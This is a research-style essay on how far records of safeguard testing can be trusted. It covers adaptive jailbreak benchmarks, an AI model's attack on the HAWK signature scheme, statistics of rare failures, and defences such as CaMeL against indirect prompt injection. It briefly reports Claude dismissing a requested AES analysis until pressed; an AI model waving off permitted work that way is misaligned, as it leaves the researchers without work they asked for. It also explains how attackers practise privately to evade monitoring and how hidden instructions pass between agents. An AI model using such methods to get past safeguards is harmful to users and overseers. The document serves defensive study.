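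OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in one of the company's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain could partly reflect the choice of attacks. If a developer collects jailbreaks by attacking an old model, most of them will be methods that work on that model, and a new model will look better against them even if it has as many weaknesses of its own.

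OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that old weaknesses had not returned, then attacking Astra with the latest automated attackers. The reruns are a fixed test, and the new attacks are an adaptive one. A developer needs both, because even an unskilled attacker can reuse an old jailbreak that still works, and a model that resists all the old ones may still fall to a new one.

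### Success on the first turn

Reports on safeguards often give the success rate for a single attempt, which can make a weak safeguard look excellent. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), measured how much the results change when the attacker can keep trying. They built 21 scenarios in which a language model has to resist manipulation, and had other language models attack it. Each attacker saw the defender's answers and could change its approach, for up to 15 rounds.

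When the researchers counted only the attacker's first turn, attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded 8.3% to 19.0% of the time. The scenarios, models and scoring were the same in both counts.

Simple repetition, without any adaptation, could produce much of the increase. An attacker with a fixed 1% chance of success in each round would succeed at least once in 15 rounds about 14% of the time. A rate of 19% would need a chance of about 1.4% per round. To separate the effect of adaptation from that of repetition, the researchers would also have to run attackers that make 15 fresh attempts without seeing the defender's answers. The distinction matters less to somebody deciding whether to rely on the safeguard, because a real attacker can both adapt and try repeatedly.

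Other results from the benchmark show more clearly that the variety of attackers matters. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one did alone. The defending models also had different weaknesses. Attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.3% of contests and GPT-5.4 in 11.1%, a difference too small to rank them. In one scenario, however, they beat Opus 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%. An attacker who learns which scenarios each model defends poorly can succeed much more often than average.

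The defending models had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not detect an attack from a run of 14 strange messages. A company that monitors whole conversations can detect such a run or close the account, so the benchmark may overstate the danger to a well-monitored service. It may understate the danger in another respect, because 15 rounds is a short campaign compared with those in Gray Swan's contest.

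An attacker may practise many times on a published model, or on an older system with similar filters, before trying the real safeguard. If each practice attempt has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. If half of such attacks also work on the real safeguard, the first attack the developer sees will succeed nearly half the time, compared with 1% for an unpractised attempt.

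Jain and colleagues' first-turn figure therefore describes an attacker who arrives without preparation, such as a bored customer. A group planning irreversible harm has good reason to prepare, and the developer will not see its earlier failed attempts. AISI's experts worked for more than seven hours to jailbreak the harder of the two systems they tested, but someone who watched only the finished jailbreak would have seen it work immediately.

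How much an attacker gains from practicing in private depends on what the attacker can copy. If the filters run only on the developer's servers, the attacker has to do the most useful practice there, where it leaves a record. This is a good reason to keep filters off users' machines, provided somebody examines the record. Keeping them on the servers doesn't protect against practice on similar systems elsewhere, and the protection is lost entirely if an attacker steals the filter.

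### HAWK and the 60-hour attack

Cryptographers have tested designs against adaptive attackers for much longer than AI companies have. They publish a design in full, invite anyone to break it, and trust it more as the attempts fail. HAWK, a method for digital signatures, went through this process. A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or website comes from the claimed source, and HAWK is meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

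NIST, the US standards agency, was considering HAWK as a standard. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, it advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). In June, Anthropic sent HAWK's designers an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (2026) describes how several copies of the model worked together to read the published research, propose ideas and test them by computer. Anthropic's researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped the model organise its work. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another kept working on it and made it work. Two rounds of expert review over two years had missed the attack. Finding, developing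 and checking it took the model about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

The attack halved HAWK's effective key size. Experts had estimated that recovering a key from a small version, which the designers had offered as a challenge, would take about 2⁶⁴ steps. The attack reduced this to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The larger keys proposed for real use remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would have restored the intended security, but it would also have made HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction, so the designers withdrew it. No users were harmed because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything yet.

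The people closest to this discovery describe it as one that humans could have made. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had been working towards an attack with a colleague, thinks only one modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

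Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) similarly concludes that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics and applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. The post argues that in public-key cryptography, which includes signatures, too few people have studied the underlying problems for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain, which leaves plenty for a tireless attacker to find.

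Some experts already had doubts about HAWK. *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes* (Mattsson, 2026) listed its immaturity and the mathematical assumption behind it as disadvantages months before the attack. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted a separate security claim that HAWK's specification had based on a published analysis. Two years of review had produced a useful record of near misses and worries, but a reader who checked only whether anybody had broken HAWK would have found no problems.

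### What long survival shows about a new attacker

A safeguard's survival is evidence about the attackers who have tried to break it, but the number of years it has survived is a poor measure of their effort. Suppose five specialists each spend 100 hours a year attacking a design, for a total of 1,000 hours over two years. A hundred copies of an AI model then attack it for 60 hours each, for a total of 6,000 hours. If the copies are as good as the specialists, the design receives six times as much scrutiny in less than three days as it did in the previous two years. The earlier record was accurate, but it reflected much less effort than "two years" suggests. Estimating the probability of failure from such a record requires further assumptions, above all that future attackers will resemble past ones.

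A good reputation can also discourage attempts to test it. Anthropic asked the same model to improve on known attacks against AES, a cipher that NIST adopted in 2001 and that computers now use almost everywhere. Claude at first refused to take the task seriously and wrote that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". After a researcher pressed it to look for new ideas, it found an attack on a weakened version of AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. People presumably reason the same way when they choose what to work on. Each further year without a break may then be weaker evidence of security than the last, because fewer people think an attack is worth trying.

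AES itself remains unbroken, though. The new attack covers only seven of its ten rounds of scrambling, and even that would take an impractical amount of data and computing. After twenty-five years of intense study, AES seems to have had much less left for the model to find than HAWK had after two. Cryptography Engineering gives another reason to expect this difference. Designers of ciphers like AES deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle, whereas a signature scheme like HAWK needs a neat mathematical structure that may hide a shortcut. A long record of withstanding attacks is more convincing when there is also an explanation of why the design should be hard to break.

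Two cases are too few to show how well a design's survival predicts its resistance to AI attackers in general. Anthropic presented the strongest attacks it had found, and its smaller results include improvements of less than tenfold against several other ciphers and related designs. A list of successes doesn't show how many designs the model tried and failed to attack.

Filters for language models have far weaker records than HAWK or AES. Their developers change them often, so each version has faced attacks for only a short time. HAWK's designers could state exactly what an attacker had to achieve, and anybody could run the attack and see a recovered key, but a filter has to recognise harm in any possible text, and its testers may disagree about whether an answer was harmful. If two years of open review could miss one modest step in a published mathematical scheme, 1,736 hours of attacks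 on a filter offer limited reassurance against an attacker more patient than the testers.

Developers can make new attacks less surprising by attacking their own safeguards with the most capable models they have, as OpenAI did with its newest automated attackers. They often have such models before anyone outside the company does, so they can sometimes test a safeguard against a new adversary first, while a failure is still harmless. This advantage lasts only while their attackers are better than everyone else's, and it is much less certain when the adversary is the newest model itself.

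## How far a record without failures can be trusted

If a filter has blocked all 10,000 dangerous requests it was tested on, it may be flawless, or the testers may have stopped too soon to see it fail. Statisticians can calculate from this record how high the failure rate could plausibly be. The calculation is sound if future requests resemble the tested ones, but an attacker has good reason to send something different.

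### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get a bound with 95% confidence, a tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

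*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, because at any higher rate the tester would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials, or almost a year of testing at one trial every ten seconds. Even that bound may be too loose for a popular service, since a system that handles ten million such requests a day could still fail ten times daily.

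### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators ask for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours from critical aircraft systems. Even if a fleet of 1,000 aircraft met this target, it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long testers would have to wait to see a failure. At one failure per billion hours, the first failure takes about 114,000 years on average on a single machine. The paper's own example is ten times stricter, at one failure per billion ten-hour flights, and would take more than a million years on one machine or 114,155 years on ten. Establishing a rate of one failure per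 billion hours by the rule of three takes longer still than the average wait, because it requires three billion hours without a failure.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli took six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs, and assumed the trend would continue. On that assumption, finding the last bug before the program reached the target failure rate would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each later bug takes longer to appear and its removal helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

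AI developers have one advantage in that they can run a filter on stored messages much faster than users would send them. Butler and Finelli allow for this case. If a system receives one input a month but can be tested on ten a second, testing would take only 16 days on average to show a failure at their stricter target rate. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. They think the main doubt is then about the test set-up and whatever judges whether an output was correct. For a language model, the judge is usually another language model. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If it misses every harmful answer of one kind, a record without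 failures is no evidence about that kind.

### Even odds of lasting as long again

The rule of three gives a limit on the failure rate. Somebody deciding whether to rely on a system may prefer to know the chance that it will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of at least *t* more is

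*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a run without failures, the odds are even that the system will go the same length of time again without one. A record of 1,000 hours without a failure therefore gives even odds of another 1,000, a 10% chance of another 9,000, and about a 0.1% chance of another million. To get even odds of a billion hours without a failure, an observer must first watch the system run for a billion hours without one.

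Only strong prior evidence can close a gap that large. Littlewood and Strigini describe an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but who can test it for only a thousand. That observer essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

### What evidence about the design can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before its first use. The design may be simple, an earlier version may have run well for years, or somebody may have proved that part of it is correct. This evidence helps, but often less than they hope. If a company's method has succeeded in all *n* of its earlier projects, and nobody knew beforehand how good the method was, the chance that it succeeds in the next one is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next project therefore has a one in twelve chance of failure, even if it is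 just like the others.

Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could defend one, but they might be able to defend a single statement about the failure rate. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of being 90% confident that the chance of a catastrophic failure from a certain unsafe state is below 0.001. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and conservative Bayesian inference gives the least favourable answer that any of them allows.

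The number of trials required can depend heavily on the assessor's starting assumptions. In an example from Salako and Muhammad's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), an assessor wants to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 tasks. If the assessor starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 trials without a failure are enough. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this assumption gives to three broad ranges of failure rate and assumed the worst within each range. The requirement rose to 46,861 trials. The assessor could skip nine-tenths of that testing only by assuming a particular smooth curve that no evidence supported.

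Conservative methods give more encouraging results if the assessor can defend some probability that the system has no relevant flaw. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that good engineering practice is evidence that a system has no such flaw, rather than evidence of any particular failure rate above zero. The table takes a system with a long failure-free record and applies a formula that Salako and Muhammad discuss.

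| Prior probability that there is no flaw | Worst-case chance of lasting as long again | Worst-case chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 0% | 0% |
| **10%** | 48% | 10% |
| **50%** | 83% | 50% |
| **90%** | 97% | 90% |

The figures in the last column do not improve however long the record without failures grows, because any flaw may be too rare for the tests to have revealed it. A single failure proves that the system has a flaw, and with no other prior evidence, the worst-case chance that the system will last drops to zero.

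Designers of a small shutdown system for a reactor might be able to defend a figure from one of the lower rows. A developer of filters for language models can hardly claim a figure much higher than the one in the top row, since AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

The record also has to distinguish between kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides when to override a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. If the log records only that a failure occurred, not which kind, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously. A filter's log has the same weakness if it doesn't separate harmless requests the filter refused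 from dangerous ones it let through.

### When an adversary chooses the inputs

All these calculations treat the next input as another draw from the same source as the tests. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that this assumption can fail even without an attacker, because the same program may be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. An attacker breaks the assumption on purpose by looking for inputs that the testers did not try.

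The trials also stop being independent when someone attacks the system. In ordinary use, one failure hardly changes the chance of another on the next request, but an attacker who gets through once can send the same message again. The failure rate may then jump from almost nothing to nearly 100% until the developer repairs the filter. If the attacker keeps quiet, the developer may go on counting the successful attacks as trials without failures.

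Deliberate search can find a failure much sooner than random use does. Suppose a message consists of 30 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to include a certain phrase. This gives 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible messages. Suppose also that exactly one of them defeats the filter. A test of a million random messages has about a 0.1% chance of including it. If users send ten million random messages a day, the filter fails about once every 107 days.

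An attacker who learns nothing from a failed attempt has to try messages one after another, as a random tester does. But many systems reveal something when they refuse, even if only by refusing some messages less firmly than others.

| What the attacker can tell from a failed attempt | Most attempts needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 1.07 billion | 204 years |
| **Whether each group of ten choices is right** | 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 | About 5 hours |
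| **Whether each single choice is right** | About 30 | 3 minutes |

The filter is the same in every row and fails on about one in a billion random messages, yet an attacker with partial feedback finds the flaw in an afternoon. Real filters don't divide so neatly into independent choices, and a developer can make the search harder by giving attackers less feedback. But the random failure rate alone is not enough to tell whether a filter would take minutes or centuries to break.

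Even innocent changes of wording can make a model much more likely to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguard. They estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia less than once in a million tries, but would do so 19% of the time when given the worst of the 25 paraphrases.

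Anthropic's paid testers made 569,000 attempts without finding a jailbreak that answered every test question. By the rule of three, this gives an upper bound of about one success in 190,000 attempts. Outside experts did find such jailbreaks, so the bound applied only to attempts like those of the paid testers.

Developers can make a similar mistake when they multiply the failure rates of several layers. Butler and Finelli imagine separately written programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two programs should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably still show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly accept the better figure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written programs processed a million inputs and failed together much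 more often than independence would predict. Those inputs came from a test generator, but an attacker would look for inputs that every layer gets wrong.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A tester can learn more from each trial by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a given prompt produces a given harmful behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. Two prompts may both produce refusals in a test even though one is a thousand times more likely to produce a harmful answer next time.

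Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a set of prompts grow in a regular way as the set gets larger. They used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The method first turns each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of prompts that score above *ψ*. For the riskiest prompts, the method assumes that a straight line relates the logarithm of this share to the score:

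ln *S*(*ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score of the riskiest of *n* future prompts, they set the share to 1/*n* and solve for it, which gives −(ln *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*. They then convert this score back into a probability.

In practice, if *p* is the chance that the riskiest prompt in a set produces a harmful answer, −ln *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that chance is one in a million (1 in 10⁶) for the riskiest of 100 prompts and one in 10,000 (1 in 10⁴) for the riskiest of 1,000. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third, so the method predicts that it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

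| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| **100 (measured)** | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| **1,000 (measured)** | 1 in 10,000 |
| **10,000 (forecast)** | About 1 in 460 |
| **100,000 (forecast)** | About 1 in 60 |
| **1,000,000 (forecast)** | About 1 in 15 |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and sampled one answer to each would probably see no harmful answers, but could still forecast harmful answers at a larger scale.

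To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong.

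Most of these forecasts concerned the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways to give the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would produce that term more than half the time.

The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test did. Forecasting from a thousand test prompts to a billion real ones is a million-fold extrapolation, and nobody has checked whether the straight line holds that far. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers would not adapt to the model. They suggest that developers could build test sets from past use and update the forecasts during deployment,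 which should help with gradual changes in what people ask.

### Later work on rare failures

Measuring a tiny elicitation probability by repeating the same question is slow. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to speed it up. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, collect its harmful answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it relative to the altered model. An answer that the altered model is 1,000 times more likely to write counts as a thousandth of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, while plain repetition needed 10 to 20 times as many. The method requires access to the model's weights and depends on another model to recognise harm.

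Their results also show that testing one answer per question can greatly understate how many questions a model will answer harmfully. When the researchers took Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful questions, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After they sampled 10,000 answers per question, the model had answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once.

An average success rate per try is a poor guide to how often an attacker will succeed after many tries. If every request has a 1% chance of success on each try, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries at each will almost certainly succeed with all of them. If one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, the average is also 1%, but 1,000 tries at each achieve no more than one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026)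 therefore estimates how the chance of success varies between requests. From 100 samples, its method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

Researchers also need a fair way to compare such estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score for estimates of probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Users can set it to penalise underestimates more than overestimates, and it still works when a method wrongly estimates a probability as zero.

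The Jones forecast failed in the later test that matters most for a first encounter. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried it on prompts from real users labeled "toxic" and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models.

They trace some of these errors to random noise and others to a true relationship that bends away from a straight line. The forecast can also fail badly when a rare kind of input is missing from the test. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were computer-optimised attacks against it. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts could not predict how the model would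 respond to an optimised one.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned the model so that its riskiest responses followed the line, which reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the password much safer. In an earlier run, before they added a necessary precaution, the forecast became more accurate partly because the model became worse, and the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The training also requires examples of the rare inputs, which a developer doesn't have for an attack nobody has invented.

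They also proved that two sources of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. Showing that test prompts closely resemble real ones overall is therefore not enough to justify a forecast of the worst case in deployment.

### Estimating the risk of a first encounter

A clean record or a forecast can put an upper bound on how often a safeguard fails under the conditions of the test. For a filter that blocks insults, that is most of what a developer needs to know, because ordinary users send most of the messages and an occasional surprise does little harm. But the first encounter with a new kind of attacker happens outside those conditions, so the bound doesn't cover it. Similarly, NASA could infer little from Mars Observer's eleven months of successful flight about whether its engine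 would restart.

Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to introduce self-driving cars gradually and expand their use as the clean record grows, so that few people are exposed while there is little evidence. This works well for failures that occur at random. But an attacker who has found a method can wait until the system is in use everywhere, so the early record will be clean whether or not the method works.

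Littlewood and Strigini suggest a way to include such doubts in the calculation. The assessor estimates the probability that the test's assumptions hold, and cautiously assumes that the system fails whenever they don't. Suppose three million clean trials have limited a filter's failure rate to one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that the next serious attacker will use something unlike anything in the tests. The cautious estimate of failure is then

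(0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 1) = 1.0001%

If there is a 1% chance that the next attack is of an unfamiliar kind that the filter would miss, three billion clean trials against familiar attacks would still leave the estimated risk of failure at 1.0000001%. Halving the chance of an unfamiliar attack, or building a filter that stops half of such attacks, would lower the risk to about 0.5%. The 1% is a guess, and more trials of the same kind can't improve that guess.

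## Designs that do not depend on knowing the attack

A builder can sometimes avoid guessing about unfamiliar attacks by relying on a fact that holds for every attack of a certain kind, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### Proofs about small changes

Researchers first did this on a large scale in image recognition. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, took an ordinary picture classifier, showed it many copies of each picture with random noise added, and used its most frequent answer. They proved that no change to the picture smaller than *R* could alter that answer, where

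*R* = (*σ* ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Here *σ* is the amount of noise, *p*_A is the chance that a noisy copy gets the most frequent answer, and *p*_B is the chance that it gets the second most frequent. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a distance along a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes 2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel, counting the step from black to white as 1.

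The proof is easiest to follow with only two possible answers, when *R* is *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*_A). An attacker who moves the picture a distance *d* moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, and for a small move the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most accuracy from the move, among all those that were right on a share *p*_A of the original cloud. Even that classifier is right on a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *d*/*σ*) of the new cloud, and this share exceeds half whenever *d* is less than *R*. With *σ* at 0.5 and *p*_A at 99%, *R* is about 1.16.

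The guarantee does not depend on how the attacker found the change or how the classifier works internally. But it covers only small changes, as shown by the results on ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 categories.

| Size of change | Pictures provably classified correctly | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 49% | 67% |
| **1** | 37% | 57% |
| **2** | 19% | 57% |
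| **3** | 12% | 44% |

A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. Much of the older research allowed 8 steps per pixel. Changing every pixel by that much in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels would give a change of size about 7, more than twice the largest in the table.

Builders can't extend the guarantee much by using more computation. They must estimate *p*_A from samples, and if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the rule of three gives a *p*_A of at least 99.7%. With *σ* at 0.5, *R* is then about 1.4. A hundred times as many copies would raise *R* only to about 2. Adding more noise would also raise *R*, but it would reduce accuracy.

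Attackers of language models aren't limited to small changes. Rando and colleagues add that developers can't formally define a harmful answer either, and they see little hope of building defences for language models on similarly firm foundations.

### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Attackers can hide instructions in the emails, web pages and files that AI agents read, which is called indirect prompt injection. Most defences try to recognise the hidden instructions or train the model to ignore them. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead uses a text's origin, rather than its wording, to limit what it can make an agent do.

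Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some job applications and send the summary to Julie. A planning model reads only this request and writes a program that fetches the applications, summarises them and sends the summary to Julie. A second, quarantined model reads the applications and writes the summary, but it has no access to email or any other tool. If an application contains an instruction to send everything to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, and the program has no step that would carry it out.

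Hidden text can still make the summary false, or determine which of the program's existing branches runs. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains that an attacker may also be able to change the data that a correct action uses, even though the two models are separate. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and the people who may read it, and checks these labels against a set of rules before every action. One rule might forbid the agent to email private data to anyone not on the list of readers. Somebody has to write those rules, and the design trusts the user, so it does not protect against a user who wants help with a weapon.

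CaMeL also makes agents less useful, because the planning model must write its program before the data is read. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on 112 industrial tasks carried out by teams of agents. Giving every agent CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The restriction seems to hurt better planners less.

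CaMeL also costs more to run. According to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as an undefended agent on a typical task. A simpler tool that cleans incoming text was about as secure on the same benchmark and used far less input. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, which is hard to analyse, and that a simpler language designed for security would allow stronger guarantees.

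Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger gap when several agents work together. In one test, an agent read a database and passed the result to a coordinating agent, which summarized it in a message to a third agent that could send email. The third agent treated that message as its user's request, so it trusted an instruction hidden in the database. Private data went to an outsider even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions, this can happen in any such system with more than one agent and a source of untrusted data.

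The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, makes agents send instructions and data separately and blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It lowered completion of the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. A separate benchmark included 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
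| **Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite** | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, either with multi-CaMeL or with no protection, so the rule of three gives the same upper bound on the attack success rate in both cases, about 0.3%. The researchers warn that the attacks may have been too weak to fool the unprotected model. For multi-CaMeL, there is also a reason why a hidden instruction can't add a new action. It applies equally to instructions nobody has written yet, provided the program that enforces the rules has no bugs.

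### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such guarantees to what AI systems do in the physical world. This would require a mathematical model of how a system's actions affect its surroundings (a world model) and a statement of which effects are acceptable (a safety specification). A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or prove a limit on the chance that it doesn't. For a system that designs drugs, the specification might limit how harmful a proposed molecule could be.

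They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence, and compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the collapse rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof applies only to a model of the world. Engineers proved that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain bugs, but proved nothing about the landing itself. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so about four in ten would still fail with perfect software. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, whereas predicting the harm from a new virus might require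 simulating a human body for years.

Advocates reply that a model doesn't have to be exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, a proof can rely on it without knowing the exact temperature. A reader of Dickson's essay adds that the proposals involve narrower questions than he suggests, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain pathogens. Such questions are much easier to answer with a proof, but a proof about listed pathogens does not cover a new one.

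Dalrymple and colleagues also note that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can include its own chance of error. If it is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n* over *n* steps. With an *ε* of 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

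An adversary makes *ε* hard to estimate by looking for situations where the model is wrong. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the approach moves the problem instead of solving it, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort directly on working out what could go wrong.

Proofs about software avoid part of this difficulty, and they have recently become much easier to produce. In 2026, ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program and proved, in the proof-checking language Lean, that decompressing a file restores the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent ran the program 105 million times on strange inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It found a memory error in the underlying Lean software, which every such proof depends on,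 and a way to crash the unverified part that opens archives. The proof worked very well for the code it covered, but an attacker would have targeted these other parts.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million British programme for research of this kind, shifted its focus towards cybersecurity in May 2026. It had planned to demonstrate that specialised systems with guarantees were safer than general chatbots. That plan rested partly on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which AI progress disproved.

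### Several layers

A builder who has no proof that a safeguard works can add a second one. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks and fail independently, together they miss 0.01%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this calculation might apply to groups of models that detect malicious inputs. But two filters may well have trouble with the same attacks.

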